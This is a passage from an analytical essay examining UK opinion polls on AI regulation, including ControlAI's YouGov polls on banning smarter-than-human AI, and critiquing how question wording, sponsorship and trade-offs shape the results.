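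Responses to a blunter question from the same period suggest that the two errors may roughly cancel out. Modhvadia cites a March 2023 poll of 2,000 UK adults by the research company Public First, in which 62% supported a new government agency to regulate AI models, similar to the one that regulates medicines. The first wave also found 62% support, but for a law rather than an agency, and the match may be a coincidence.

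The institutes did ask one question with a real trade-off. They told people that it may not always be possible to explain how an AI system reached a decision, and asked them to choose between accuracy, explanations and human decision-makers. Only 10% in 2022 and 8% in 2024 put accuracy first. Giving up accuracy is a more concrete sacrifice than "slower development", because a less accurate system would sometimes get a person's loan or diagnosis wrong. However, people were choosing how AI should make decisions, and the institutes didn't ask whether the law should require what they chose.

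The comfort question more directly supports another of the Ada Lovelace Institute's arguments, that rules would help people accept AI. If most people expect to feel more comfortable with AI once there are laws, ministers who want the public to use it have a reason to legislate. But the survey records only people's predictions about their own feelings. They might grow comfortable with AI through habit, whether or not there is a law, or stay uneasy after Parliament had acted.

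### Left, right, libertarian and authoritarian

Sippy and colleagues tested whether the 72% came mainly from the left, since support for regulating business usually depends on politics. They used two scales from the British Social Attitudes survey. One runs from left to right on economic questions, and the other from libertarian to authoritarian on matters such as obedience, censorship and criminal sentences. A "libertarian" here is someone with liberal social views, who may be happy with high taxes. The researchers compared the third of respondents nearest each end of each scale.

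| Would make them more comfortable | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| Approval by a government regulator | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |

The gaps are small compared with the level of support. Even among the most right-wing third, 70% chose the law option. The left and right disagree much more about the uses of AI than about whether laws would make them more comfortable with it. On average, the right thought the benefits of AI in welfare assessments outweighed their concerns, while the left thought the opposite. Among the left, 63% worried that police facial recognition would lead to false accusations, compared with 45% of the right.

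The libertarians' higher score can be consistent with wanting the state to keep out. The law option began with prohibiting certain uses of AI, and many libertarians would probably most like to prohibit the state's own uses. A quarter of them worried that police facial recognition would discriminate against some groups, compared with 9% of authoritarians.

Sippy and colleagues then estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. They concluded that income and digital skills were stronger predictors of attitudes to regulation than politics was. Their results are in log odds, but can be converted into probabilities. For someone with a 72% chance of ticking the law option, moving one step towards the authoritarian end of a scale from 1 to 5 lowers the chance to about 68%. Lacking basic digital skills or being in the low-income group would each lower it from 72%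 to 60%.

This comparison makes the conclusion look slightly stronger than it is, because it compares one step on a five-point scale with the whole difference between having digital skills and not having them. Two steps towards the authoritarian end would lower the chance to 63%, a drop close to the effect of income. Each step on the left-right scale changes the chance by only about half as much, so the case that economic ideology matters little is stronger.

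The income result affects how to read the empty boxes. People on low incomes had a worse opinion of AI than richer people and were more likely to be uncomfortable with AI making decisions about their lives (68%, compared with 63% overall). Yet they were less likely to say that laws would help. It's hard to believe that they want companies left alone. Some of them may have dealt with enough official systems to doubt that a new law would do much for people like them.

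### The December 2025 poll

In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute polled the public again, this time only about regulation. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), an opinion article by one of the institute's associate directors, describes the poll as nationally representative, with 1,928 adults from across the UK. The article doesn't name the polling company or explain how the company found respondents, so there is no basis for giving the results the extra weight a random sample would deserve.

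In answer to one question, 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and only 1% said it was "not at all" important. A press release from the institute, republished as *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), reported this as 89% support for "an independent regulator for AI, equipped with enforcement powers", a more specific proposal than the one in the question. But answers to separate questions about powers do support it. Majorities of 82% to 89% thought that government or regulators should be able to require safety testing, remove harmful tools from public access and halt the use of products found to cause harm.

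The support for mandatory safety testing is awkward for Jonathan Reynolds, who opposes it, but respondents were not asked to weigh testing against the loss of access to new models that he fears.

Other questions did mention a drawback. An equally large share, 89%, agreed that AI products should stay off the market until they are "proved to be safe", even if this causes delays. Of all the results from the two institutes, this comes nearest to support for swift intervention, because respondents who agreed were favouring caution before any harm had happened and accepting delay. But acquiescence will have raised the figure somewhat, since respondents were asked to agree or disagree with a statement. The statement also doesn't mention a law, and a respondent might expect companies to hold products back voluntarily. Few people would agree with the opposite statement, that companies should release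 products before anyone has shown them to be safe.

Responses to another statement in the poll give a rough check on how firmly people held this view. It stressed the importance of keeping pace with other countries, "even if this means lighter rules", and 38% agreed. If the same people answered both, at least 27% must have agreed with both, because 89% and 38% add up to 127%. So at least seven in ten of those who would accept lighter rules to keep up also wanted products held back until proved safe. The two positions can be consistent, since "lighter rules" might still include a safety test, but some of these people probably agreed with each statement just because it mentioned something good.

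Almost three quarters agreed that ethical or social objections can justify restricting or banning some uses of AI, including economically beneficial ones. That is a large majority for giving up a benefit, but it is lower than the 89% who supported delaying a product for safety, so people seem somewhat less willing to ban a profitable use on moral grounds.

Parker also reports that, when asked about how the government regulates AI, 84% were concerned about it "putting the needs of the technology sector ahead of the public". The press release describes them as people who fear that the government *will* do this. But people can be concerned about something they think unlikely, such as a house fire, and respondents who had never considered the matter might well start to feel concerned on reading the question.

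### Trust in those who would do the regulating

The concern about favouritism fits a wider pattern of low trust, though the level depends a good deal on the question. *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* reports that 51% of people do not trust large technology companies to act in the public's interest, compared with 69% for social media companies and 59% for the government. On this measure, people trust the government less than they trust large technology companies. The website that republished the press release added these figures to it.

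The first wave of the institutes' survey had found the opposite order when it asked who should *build* AI. For a system to assess welfare claims, 66% were concerned about a private company developing it and 51% about another government department. For cancer scans, the figures were 61% and 44%. The government's standing may have fallen between 2022 and 2025, but the questions differ too much to show whether it did. A general question about "the government" probably makes people think of ministers, and a government department building software provokes a weaker reaction.

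More recent surveys have not found high trust. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) describes a survey of more than 2,000 adults by the polling company Opinium for the innovation charity Nesta. It found that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% thought AI dangerous and unsuitable for the public sector. The consultancy EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (May 2026) reported that trust in both companies and governments to manage AI data remained low. Only 14% of consumers were comfortable with fully autonomous AI, though 74% had used AI recently. EY sells advice on AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in finding that companies need more of it.

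People can use AI without trusting those in charge of it. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks about AI*, based on an Ipsos survey of 3,727 UK adults in May and June 2025, found that even people with good personal experiences of AI remained concerned about its effect on society. The institute, which strongly favours wider use of AI, concluded that the government must build trust if people are to adopt the technology. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*, which announced the findings, proposed "good governance and increased public engagement" as the remedy.

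Whether low trust strengthens the case for quick action depends on whom the public distrusts and why. Distrust of companies strengthens the case for binding regulation, because people who distrust a company have little reason to rely on its voluntary promises. It also gives some reason to act quickly, because as long as Britain asks AI companies to be transparent instead of requiring it, the public is relying on the goodwill of firms that about half of people distrust.

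Distrust of government can lead people to support either quick action or restraint. Some people, like Denise, doubt that ministers understand AI well enough and conclude that the government should wait. Others suspect that ministers will side with the technology industry. They worry about weak rules rather than clumsy ones, and may see delay as another favour to the industry. But they could be just as suspicious of a bill that ministers rushed out after a few meetings with AI companies.

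Many people must have both doubts. In 2023, 68% of people had low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Dreksler and colleagues, and in 2025, 84% were concerned about favouritism. If both figures had come from a single survey, at least 52% of the public would have been in both groups. No survey here asked such people whether they would rather have a flawed law soon or a better one later.

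Their preference for *independent* regulation is at least a reasonable response to both worries. A regulator with its own technical staff could know more than ministers do and be less exposed to lobbying, although regulators can become too close to the industries they oversee. In 2024, half of the public felt current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, and 27% felt they did. An independent regulator would take many of those decisions away from ministers, but Parliament would have to give it powers, and the government largely controls which bills Parliament has time to pass.

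## ControlAI's polls on superintelligence

Someone who wants rules for AI may or may not want to stop companies building superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group that works in Britain and the United States, wants governments to stop it. ControlAI's *About Us* explains why: nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, so a successful attempt to build it would risk human extinction. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, sets out the group's plan for national laws prohibiting superintelligence, followed by international agreements modelled on those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. More than 125 UK lawmakers back its campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national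 and global security threat?*

ControlAI has also paid YouGov to ask the public about its proposals. YouGov questioned 2,344 UK adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives these levels of support:

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Compulsory testing of advanced models by AISI | 82% |
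| Holding companies legally accountable for harm from AI | 82% |
| Monitoring large clusters of computers | 76% |
| Prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| Making AISI a regulator | 74% |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| Licensing AI development | 71% |
| Prohibiting AI that could repeatedly improve itself | 63% |
| Prohibiting smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

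The lowest figure, 60%, has a margin of error of two points, so chance can't explain any of these majorities. The safety regime had 87% support and the ban on smarter-than-human AI had 60%, so at least 27% of adults supported the regime without supporting the ban.

There is also a 13-point gap between support for halting the "quick development" of superintelligence and support for prohibiting smarter-than-human AI. Someone who wants companies to build superintelligence slowly and carefully could support the halt and oppose the ban. An earlier YouGov poll for the group, on 18 and 19 October 2023, found almost the same gap. According to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 74% thought public policy should prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, and 60% thought it should prevent AI from acquiring them at all. In answer to another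 question in 2023, 60% also supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. The questions may not have been identical, but these results show no sign that support for a ban grew over the 15 months between the polls.

The 2023 press release gives more detail on opposition. In that poll, 74% agreed that companies should have to register large training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), 8% disagreed and 18% didn't know. A global watchdog for AI had 78% support and 8% opposition. Slowing the increase in AI's capabilities was less popular, with 57% in support and 24% opposed. Two years later, 78% of Britons chose regulation "even if this slows down the development of AI" in YouGov's trade-off question. People seem more willing to accept a slowdown as a side effect of regulation than as its aim, though opinion may also have changed between the polls.

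### What the sponsor controls

ControlAI wanted high numbers but couldn't fabricate them, because YouGov drew the samples from its own panel, weighted them and counted the answers. YouGov would lose a lot of business if clients suspected it of distorting results. A reputable pollster will also usually object to a grossly leading question. A sponsor can influence a poll mostly through the questions it asks and how it uses the answers.

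All ten measures in the table restrict AI companies or hold them to account. ControlAI's summary reports no results on what people might lose, such as whether they would still want licensing if it made products more expensive. That is a reasonable choice for a group that wants to know how popular its policies would be, but it leaves out the kind of question most likely to lower support.

The order of the questions can also affect the answers. People who have just read about AI breaking out of its environment will probably be more willing to ban smarter-than-human AI than people who have just read about AI finding tumours. People who have agreed to several controls in a row may also feel inconsistent if they refuse the next. The summary doesn't give the order of the questions, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

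Definitions are especially important here because many respondents know little about the subject and have to rely on the pollster's description. In a 2024 poll of UK adults published by the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, 40% had been unaware that leading AI companies were trying to create superintelligence. ControlAI reports that respondents strongly preferred a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers" to "the current unregulated approach". If respondents saw those words, the comparison was hardly fair, because existing regulators already cover many uses of AI and an opponent could have described the same framework as one that makes companies ask officials for permission.

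The sponsor can also influence what gets published. GLA Opinion Research's *AI for Londoners Polling* (2025) states that no information from a YouGov poll of Londoners about AI may be released without the consent of both YouGov and the Greater London Authority, which commissioned the poll. ControlAI's contract may have been different, but a condition like this lets a client withhold an unwelcome result and lets the pollster block a misleading one. Clients can also choose when to publish. ControlAI gave its 2025 results exclusively to *TIME*, which published them on 6 February, days before world leaders met in Paris to discuss AI.

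ControlAI, which sponsored the polls, describes some of the results imprecisely. Its 2023 release first presents the 86% as support for a ban on deepfakes, and later as support for a ban on *non-consensual* deepfakes, which is a much narrower policy. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports the 87% from 2025 as support for a law that would require developers to prove that their systems are safe. ControlAI describes it as support for "a safety regime", which could be far weaker than such a law.

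None of this makes it likely that sponsorship created the majorities. ControlAI published its weak result on slowing AI down along with the strong ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute's statement about keeping products off the market until "proved to be safe" got 89% agreement, close to ControlAI's 87%. The institute also wants more regulation, so its poll isn't a neutral check. But the Center for Data Innovation's poll, which had no connection with ControlAI's campaign, found majority support for making AI companies legally liable and requiring them to disclose details of their models.

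### "Prove their systems are safe before release"

ControlAI's summary and Perrigo's article describe the questions without reproducing them in full. According to Perrigo, the most popular measure was "a law requiring AI developers to prove their systems are safe before release". Respondents could interpret almost every word of that phrase in more than one way.

The clearest part of the wording is "a law requiring". People who said yes were supporting binding regulation, because a company's voluntary promise wouldn't satisfy this wording. People who told the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes that laws would make them more comfortable with AI weren't necessarily supporting binding regulation.

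"AI developers" could mean the few companies that build the most powerful models or anyone who writes AI software, including a three-person firm selling an invoice-sorting app. Miotti told Perrigo that he wants "narrow, targeted, surgical AI regulation" for the most powerful models only. Respondents who wanted the same would have answered yes, but so would any who wanted wider regulation, perhaps because they had the scammers' voice-cloning tools in mind.

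The strictest word is "prove". Taken literally, it would stop the release of advanced models for now, because no one can prove that a general-purpose model is safe. AISI's staff can find dangers in a model, but they can't show that they have found them all. Miotti wants companies to hold off from superintelligence "until we know how to prove" that it is safe, which implies that we don't yet. Most respondents probably had in mind a more familiar kind of test that companies can pass, like the checks on a new car. Some might have been surprised to learn that the wording they supported implied a moratorium.

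"Safe" has the same problem, since people drive cars and take medicines that sometimes kill. The law would have to specify which dangers count and how much risk is acceptable.

"Before release" puts the burden of proof on the company before anyone gets hurt, so in that respect the answer supports swift intervention over waiting until problems appear. But the phrase refers to when in a product's life the check should happen, not when Parliament should pass the law. It also covers only release, so a company could build a dangerous model and use it internally without breaking such a law. ControlAI mainly fears what happens when somebody builds superintelligence, whether or not it ever goes on sale.

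### "Outlawing" AI that is "smarter than human"

The ban, which Perrigo describes as "outlawing the development of 'smarter-than-human' AI models", does cover building such models. Supporting it goes much further than supporting a safety check, because the ban would stop research as well as products, and a company could not avoid it by passing a test.

"Outlawing" also has no end date, which makes it stricter than a 2025 call for a ban that more than 800 prominent people signed. A commentary published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, describes that call as seeking to prohibit superintelligence until there was public consent and a scientific consensus that it could be developed safely. Presumably only some of the 60% would accept lifting a ban on those terms. The stricter wording could also have lowered the figure, because some people who rejected a permanent ban might have supported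 a conditional one.

The hardest term to interpret is "smarter-than-human". Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, and nobody proposes to outlaw those. Respondents could take the term to mean AI that is better than an average person at most things, better than any expert at everything, or clever enough to take over the world. ControlAI campaigns against AI *far* smarter than humans, but the term would also cover a system only slightly better than a good doctor or engineer. If respondents read it that way, 60% supported a wider ban than the one ControlAI is asking for. They may have supported a narrower ban if they were thinking only of AI that could take over the world.

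A ban of this kind has to come before the technology does, so supporters can't consistently want the government to wait until the harm is known. How soon they want a law depends on when they expect smarter-than-human AI. Ahmed wrote in July 2026 that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, could be as little as three years away, which would make a law urgent for supporters who believe it. A supporter who expects the technology in 2060 can still agree with ministers that there is no hurry.

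The answer also doesn't show what people think Britain should do if other countries carry on. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's campaign, told Ahmed that the UK is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". If so, a purely British ban would prevent little of the development that worries her. ControlAI's 2023 question about a treaty fits the problem better. It also got 60%, which suggests that many people dislike the idea of smarter-than-human AI and don't think much about which body would ban it.

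### How many people fear the worst

Whether people say they fear extinction depends very much on how the pollster asks, so that fear may not be why they want a ban.

YouGov's two results from 2025 seem to conflict. In one, 75% of UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, and 20% were not. In the other, people in nine countries could choose up to three causes of human extinction as the most likely, and an average of 13% chose AI, compared with 40% for climate change and 30% for a pandemic. English and colleagues concluded that people seem unlikely to regard AI as an existential threat.

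The list question can't support that conclusion, because it measures how respondents rank the causes of extinction rather than how likely they think each one is. If every respondent had thought AI was likely to cause extinction but ranked it fourth, AI would have scored 0%. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible could still have ticked AI as one of the least unlikely causes. The British figure could also be higher than the average, since Britons are more negative about AI than most of the nationalities in YouGov's research.

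The wording behind the 75% figure, by contrast, makes it easy to agree. "Could eventually" covers any danger at any time, however remote. Respondents might take "threat to humanity" to mean mass unemployment, or children never learning to write for themselves, rather than extinction. Someone could also say they are "concerned" because the outcome would be terrible, even if they think it very unlikely.

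YouGov has since used blunter wording. In *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), dated 10 September, it asked whether AI "ending all human life" was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". This removes the ambiguity of "threat", because nobody can mistake it for a question about jobs. Respondents also judge AI on its own instead of choosing between it and nuclear war for a place on a list. But they have to decide for themselves how likely something must be to count as realistic. One respondent may call a 1% chance realistic because the stakes are so high, while another may call a 10% chance unrealistic because it probably won't happen.

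One set of beliefs can produce all these answers. Suppose Denise, the payroll owner, puts the chance of human extinction this century at 3% from nuclear war, 2% from climate change, 1.5% from a pandemic and 1% from AI. She tells YouGov that she is somewhat concerned about AI but leaves it off her list of three, and she could answer yes or no when asked whether it is a realistic prospect. She would belong to both the worried 75% and the 87% who didn't pick AI, so a campaigner and a sceptic could each correctly count her as support.

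Extinction also isn't most people's first thought about AI. Around the time of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, 18% of Britons said they thought first of the risk to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday life, such as jobs and society. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that these figures had barely changed since May, despite months of alarming headlines.

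### Supporting a ban without much fear

In January 2025, 60% supported outlawing smarter-than-human AI, but in December only 29% were "very concerned". If neither figure changed much between those dates, at least 31% of adults would ban it without being very concerned, and they would make up more than half of the ban's supporters. If the share of Britons who put AI among the top three causes of extinction is close to 13%, at least about 47% would ban it without considering it one of the most likely causes.

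Respondents' answers may be consistent, since people often favour precautions against things they don't expect. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* describes an earlier survey in which 64% wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, and 62% wanted plans for meteorites. A small risk is enough to justify such plans because they cost little.

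A ban could cost a great deal more. On a simple view that counts only extinction and lost benefits, it is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *B*

where *p* is the chance that building superintelligence would end humanity, *r* is the share of that risk the ban would remove, *L* is how bad extinction would be and *B* is the value of the benefits given up. Take a person who puts *p* at 1% and thinks extinction 1,000 times as bad as losing the benefits, so that *L* is 1,000 and *B* is 1. If she expects the ban to remove half the risk, the left side is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5, and she should support it. If she thinks other countries would ignore it and only a hundredth of the risk would go, the left side is 0.1 and she should oppose it. Her fear of extinction is the same in both cases.

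Few people calculate this when answering a poll, but the formula shows why far more people can support a ban than are seriously afraid. For many people *B* is probably close to zero. In the Center for Data Innovation's poll, only 21% thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. People who see no use for something will support banning it on a mild suspicion of harm. This evidence gives some support to Miotti's claim, made to Perrigo, that the public wants "systems that help them, not systems that replace them".

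In the Center for Data Innovation's poll, a ban on new AI research was the only policy tested that more people thought a bad idea than a good one. Many people apparently want to stop superintelligence and let other AI research continue, which is roughly what ControlAI wants too. But companies are trying to reach superintelligence by improving general-purpose models, the same kind that people use to write letters and check symptoms, so an effective ban might at some point have to stop those models from improving. People who support a ban on superintelligence, which does not yet exist, might feel differently if the ban also stopped improvements to the AI assistants they use.

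ControlAI called its 2025 results a "public mandate", but a year later Miotti wrote that most of the public was "still in the dark" about the risks of superintelligence. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. If most people had barely considered the subject before YouGov asked about it, their answers are better evidence of how they would react to a proposed ban than of existing demand for one. Their instinct could still be sound even if they know little about the technology, and learning more might strengthen it, as ControlAI clearly expects.

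## Polls that mention growth, jobs and international competition

ControlAI's summary of its polls includes no question about what Britain might lose by regulating AI. Public First, which conducted the 2024 poll that the Center for Data Innovation published, did ask about a loss, and a specific one. It made people choose between two aims for the country:

- The UK "should seek to stay at the technological frontier" and have "the world's most powerful systems", which would mean "developing new AI systems rapidly"
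- The UK should develop AI "responsibly", at the price of "slowing down and letting other countries like China take the lead"

Responsible development won by 43% to 39%, and 18% didn't know.

An analyst at the Center for Data Innovation wrote the foreword, but the report doesn't name whoever paid for the polling or give the number of respondents. The number matters, because a four-point gap could easily be luck in a small sample. For the gap between two answers to the same question, the formula is

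margin of error = 1.96 × √( (0.43 + 0.39 − 0.04²) / *n* )

The margin of error is 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents and 4.0 with 2,000. The gap therefore reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only with about 2,000 respondents, or more after weighting. Public First questioned 2,000 people for its March 2023 poll. If its 2024 poll was the same size, the lead for responsible development is borderline, and it is safest to call the result a tie.

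The result is also old. Public First finished polling before the 2024 general election was called, when only about one in seven UK adults regularly used a chatbot.

### Why the result was so close

YouGov's trade-off question, which mentioned only a slowdown in AI development, produced a majority of 78% to 8% for regulation. Much of the difference is probably because neither of Public First's options mentioned regulation. Someone who wants both strict rules and British leadership in AI could consistently choose regulation in YouGov's poll and the frontier in Public First's, so the 39% can't be counted as supporters of regulatory restraint.

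Public First also made speed sound much more attractive than YouGov did. YouGov's alternative to regulation was a less regulated industry, which few people would want for its own sake. Public First offered the most powerful AI in the world, mentioned no drawback to it, and made the drawback of going slowly easy to picture by naming a rival.

Answers to another question in the same poll suggest how much the mention of rivals mattered. When Public First asked about the pace of advanced AI in general, 10% wanted to accelerate its development, 35% wanted to keep to the current pace and 40% wanted to slow it down. So at least 29% of the public wanted Britain at the frontier but did not want AI as a whole to speed up. Some of them might be happy for all countries to slow down together, but not for Britain to slow down alone. In line with this, 68% supported an intergovernmental organisation to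 monitor AI safety.

The explanations people gave in their own words support this. Those who chose the frontier mostly feared that Britain would fall behind economically or come to depend on other countries. One 26-year-old man wanted to keep up "so we are able to deal with any threats", which is a safety argument for speed. Those who chose responsible development gave more varied reasons. A 61-year-old man told Public First that "doing something properly is more important than doing it first", while a 55-year-old woman thought the country had more important issues. She sounds indifferent to AI rather than afraid of it.

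### Now, later or carefully

Public First also asked about timing, which few pollsters do. For each policy on a long list, people could say that it should happen now, or that it wasn't necessary yet but they were open to it later. The share who wanted a policy now was 70% for making AI companies legally liable for harm, 68% for making them disclose details of their models, and 63% for keeping track of the data centres and chips used to develop advanced AI. Majorities therefore supported acting soon on these policies, although the list mentioned no costs.

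Yet 56% of the same respondents agreed that the country needed to move cautiously before creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. This is closer to support for restraint than anything in the China question. People's tendency to agree with survey statements will have raised the figure, since few would argue for moving carelessly. Since 70% and 56% add up to 126%, at least 26% wanted both to make companies liable now and to be cautious about new laws. Some of them may have meant that Parliament should start now and draft carefully. Others, like Denise, the payroll owner, may like each policy on the list but doubt that ministers are ready to write it into law.

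### Naming China again in 2025

Diffusion's UK AI Compass survey, from December 2025, provides newer evidence on how people respond when a question names China, though it didn't repeat Public First's wording. The full report, UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI*, describes an experiment that randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question. All three asked how important it was that the UK develop its own AI, but one added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" and another added "before China does".

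With no rival named, 53% said it was extremely or very important. This rose to 63% when the question named the United States and 55% when it named China. The survey's margin of error of 2.7 points implies an effective sample of about 1,300, or roughly 440 people for each version of the question. With groups of that size, chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference of more than about six or seven points. It could therefore explain the 2-point rise for China, but is unlikely to explain the 10-point rise for the United States.

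UK Compass argues that mentioning China polarised people instead, because the share answering "extremely important" rose from 25% to 32% while the share answering "not very important at all" rose from 7% to 10%. The evidence for this is weak, because the first rise is barely larger than chance could explain and the second is small enough to be due to chance.

Mentioning a race with China did little to make people keener on British AI. This suggests that Public First's near-tie may have had as much to do with its attractive frontier option as with fear of China. But the experiment measured only how important people thought British AI was, not whether they would give up anything for it.

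The Ada Lovelace Institute came closer to testing support for restraint itself. In its poll, 38% agreed with keeping pace with other countries even if this meant lighter rules, but respondents could only agree or disagree. The UK Compass survey made people choose between saying that AI companies need lawful access to copyrighted material to keep the UK competitive and saying that creators should have to give permission and receive payment. Only 17% chose the first option, while 70% chose the second. National competitiveness seems to persuade far fewer people when they can see who would lose out.

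### AI as an economic risk

Warnings about lost growth should only worry people who expect AI to bring growth, and many Britons don't. The Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos found in mid-2025 that 39% of UK adults saw AI mainly as a risk to the economy and 20% mainly as an opportunity. The sample is unusually good for a question about technology because it came from a probability panel, and Ipsos gives panel members a device and internet access if they have none.

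The other 41% took neither side, so the public is far from a consensus that AI will damage the economy. But a minister who argues that regulation would prevent an AI boom would be addressing a public in which only one adult in five sees AI mainly as an economic opportunity.

The institute drew a different lesson. It supports the government's plans to spread AI through the economy and public services, and it worried that the public would not go along with them. When Ipsos asked what stood in the way of using generative AI, the most common answer, at 38%, was a lack of trust in what AI produces. The institute reasoned that people who don't trust AI won't use it, so useful systems will spread slowly and the government's growth plans will suffer. To build "justified trust", it wanted the government to test AI in public services and publish the results, train people to use it, and give existing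 regulators more money and expertise. It advised against a single, all-encompassing AI bill.

This argument conflates several kinds of trust. The 38% were talking about content, such as chatbots making things up. A better-funded regulator might do little about that, and a more accurate chatbot would not reassure someone who thinks ministers favour the technology industry. Among people over 55, the biggest barrier was lack of interest rather than distrust.

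### Does using AI make people less afraid of it?

In the survey's most quoted comparison, 56% of people who had not used generative AI in the previous year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at least weekly at work. These figures cover only adults in work, about half the sample. The Tony Blair Institute's press release *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025) called this an "experience gap" and proposed a national programme of education and outreach to "clear the fog" around AI.

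The phrase suggests that experience causes the difference. Experience may cause some of it, since a person who has used a chatbot to rewrite a difficult email has seen a benefit first-hand. But it is equally possible that people who already fear AI choose not to use it. Something else, such as having an office job or liking new gadgets, could also make people both more likely to use AI and less likely to fear it.

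The institute tried to address the third possibility by adjusting for age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity. Weekly users were still 20% more likely than less frequent users to see AI as an opportunity for society, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to users being younger or richer. The adjustment can't account for unmeasured differences, such as how curious people were about AI before they tried it, or show whether regular use or the positive view came first. The institute concedes that the relationship may be circular, and warns in an appendix against treating any of the results as evidence of cause and effect.

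Events since then don't fit the optimistic reading very well. Weekly use of AI seems to have grown from about a third of Britons in late 2025 to half in October 2026. If taking up AI cut a person's chance of seeing it as a risk from 56% to 26%, that growth should have lowered the national figure by about five points (17% of the population multiplied by 0.30). Yet YouGov reported in September 2026 that Britons were increasingly worried. Bad news about AI may have outweighed a real calming effect, but any such effect wasn't strong enough to reverse the trend.

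In April 2026, King's College London found that 56% of university students used AI at least a few times a week for their work or studies, compared with 33% of workers. 43% of students thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public. But students were about as worried as the public about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI (68% and 69%), and more of them expected AI to destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest (34% and 22%). Greater familiarity with AI seems to go with a more positive view of the tools, but no less worry about their effect on the economy.

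To test whether using AI reduces fear of it, researchers could give training and a subscription to a random half of a group of non-users, then survey the whole group again after six months. Even if use did reduce fear, it might not reduce support for regulation, because people can enjoy using a technology and still want it regulated.

### Jobs against growth

King's College London surveyed 2,000 members of the public aged 16 and over, and separate samples of young people, students and employers. Only 17% of the public expected AI to create at least as many jobs as it eliminates. Half thought that widespread job losses from AI would do more economic damage than an ordinary recession, because the technology would keep advancing and put people out of work again before they had recovered.

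People were less worried about their own jobs. Most workers (55%) weren't worried that AI would replace them, while 38% were. When asked where AI's economic benefits would go, 65% said mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% said society would share them fairly. Someone who expects the benefits to go mainly to investors and large companies would also expect slower growth from AI to hurt mostly other people.

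The researchers then asked two questions that each gave a drawback for both options. In the first, people chose between regulating AI companies closely, even if that slowed development and innovation, and letting them develop AI as fast as possible, even if that risked unintended harm. YouGov's question, by contrast, gave no real drawback to free development. Close regulation was chosen by 66% and fast development by 13%.

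In the second, people chose between protecting jobs and working conditions, even if AI spread more slowly and economic growth was weaker, and encouraging businesses to adopt AI to boost growth, even if some jobs were lost or changed. Protection won by 53% to 22%. (A heading in the report gives 55%, but 53% is the figure in the chart.)

The table sets these results beside the two earlier trade-offs.

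| Poll | Cost of caution named in the question | Chose caution | Chose speed or growth | Don't know or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, late 2025 | Slower AI development | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| King's College London, 2026 | Slower development and innovation | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| King's College London, 2026 | Slower adoption and weaker growth | 53% | 22% | 25% |
| Public First, 2024 | Countries like China take the lead | 43% | 39% | 18% |

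Support for caution is lower in polls that describe the economic trade-off more concretely. This pattern is limited evidence, because the pollsters, dates and answer options also differ. Only the two middle rows come from the same people in the same week. Between them, support for the cautious option fell by 13 points and support for the alternative rose by nine, a shift too large to be explained by chance. But the second question was about protecting jobs, and someone can want tight safety rules for AI companies without wanting to hold back businesses that use AI.

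So support for caution probably does fall when a question mentions a downside. Caution still led by more than 30 points when that downside was weaker growth, the most ordinary one in the table.

A result from the UK Compass survey suggests that support for caution might be weaker when the alternative promises health benefits than when it promises growth. Asked to choose between two policies on health records, 48% of people preferred to keep the records from private companies altogether, while 41% preferred to let the NHS share anonymised data with trusted researchers and companies to develop treatments. The same respondents had backed giving government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, rather than leaving companies to manage safety voluntarily, by 78% to 10%. However, that question didn't mention anything they might lose. Privacy isn't the same issue as AI safety, and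 one comparison can't establish a rule, but the NHS result gives some reason to doubt that the 78% majority would survive every argument about the drawbacks of regulation.

The two researchers who led the work behind King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) interpreted the findings differently. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist, says the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to "do it better". Bobby Duffy, who directs the university's Policy Institute, says the public's instinct is to "move more carefully". Simperl is right that accepting a slowdown is different from asking for one, and more people expected to use AI in future (43%) than didn't (26%). But Duffy's description better fits the 48% who said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies and the majorities who were prepared to see AI develop and spread more slowly.

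### Six groups in the UK AI Compass survey

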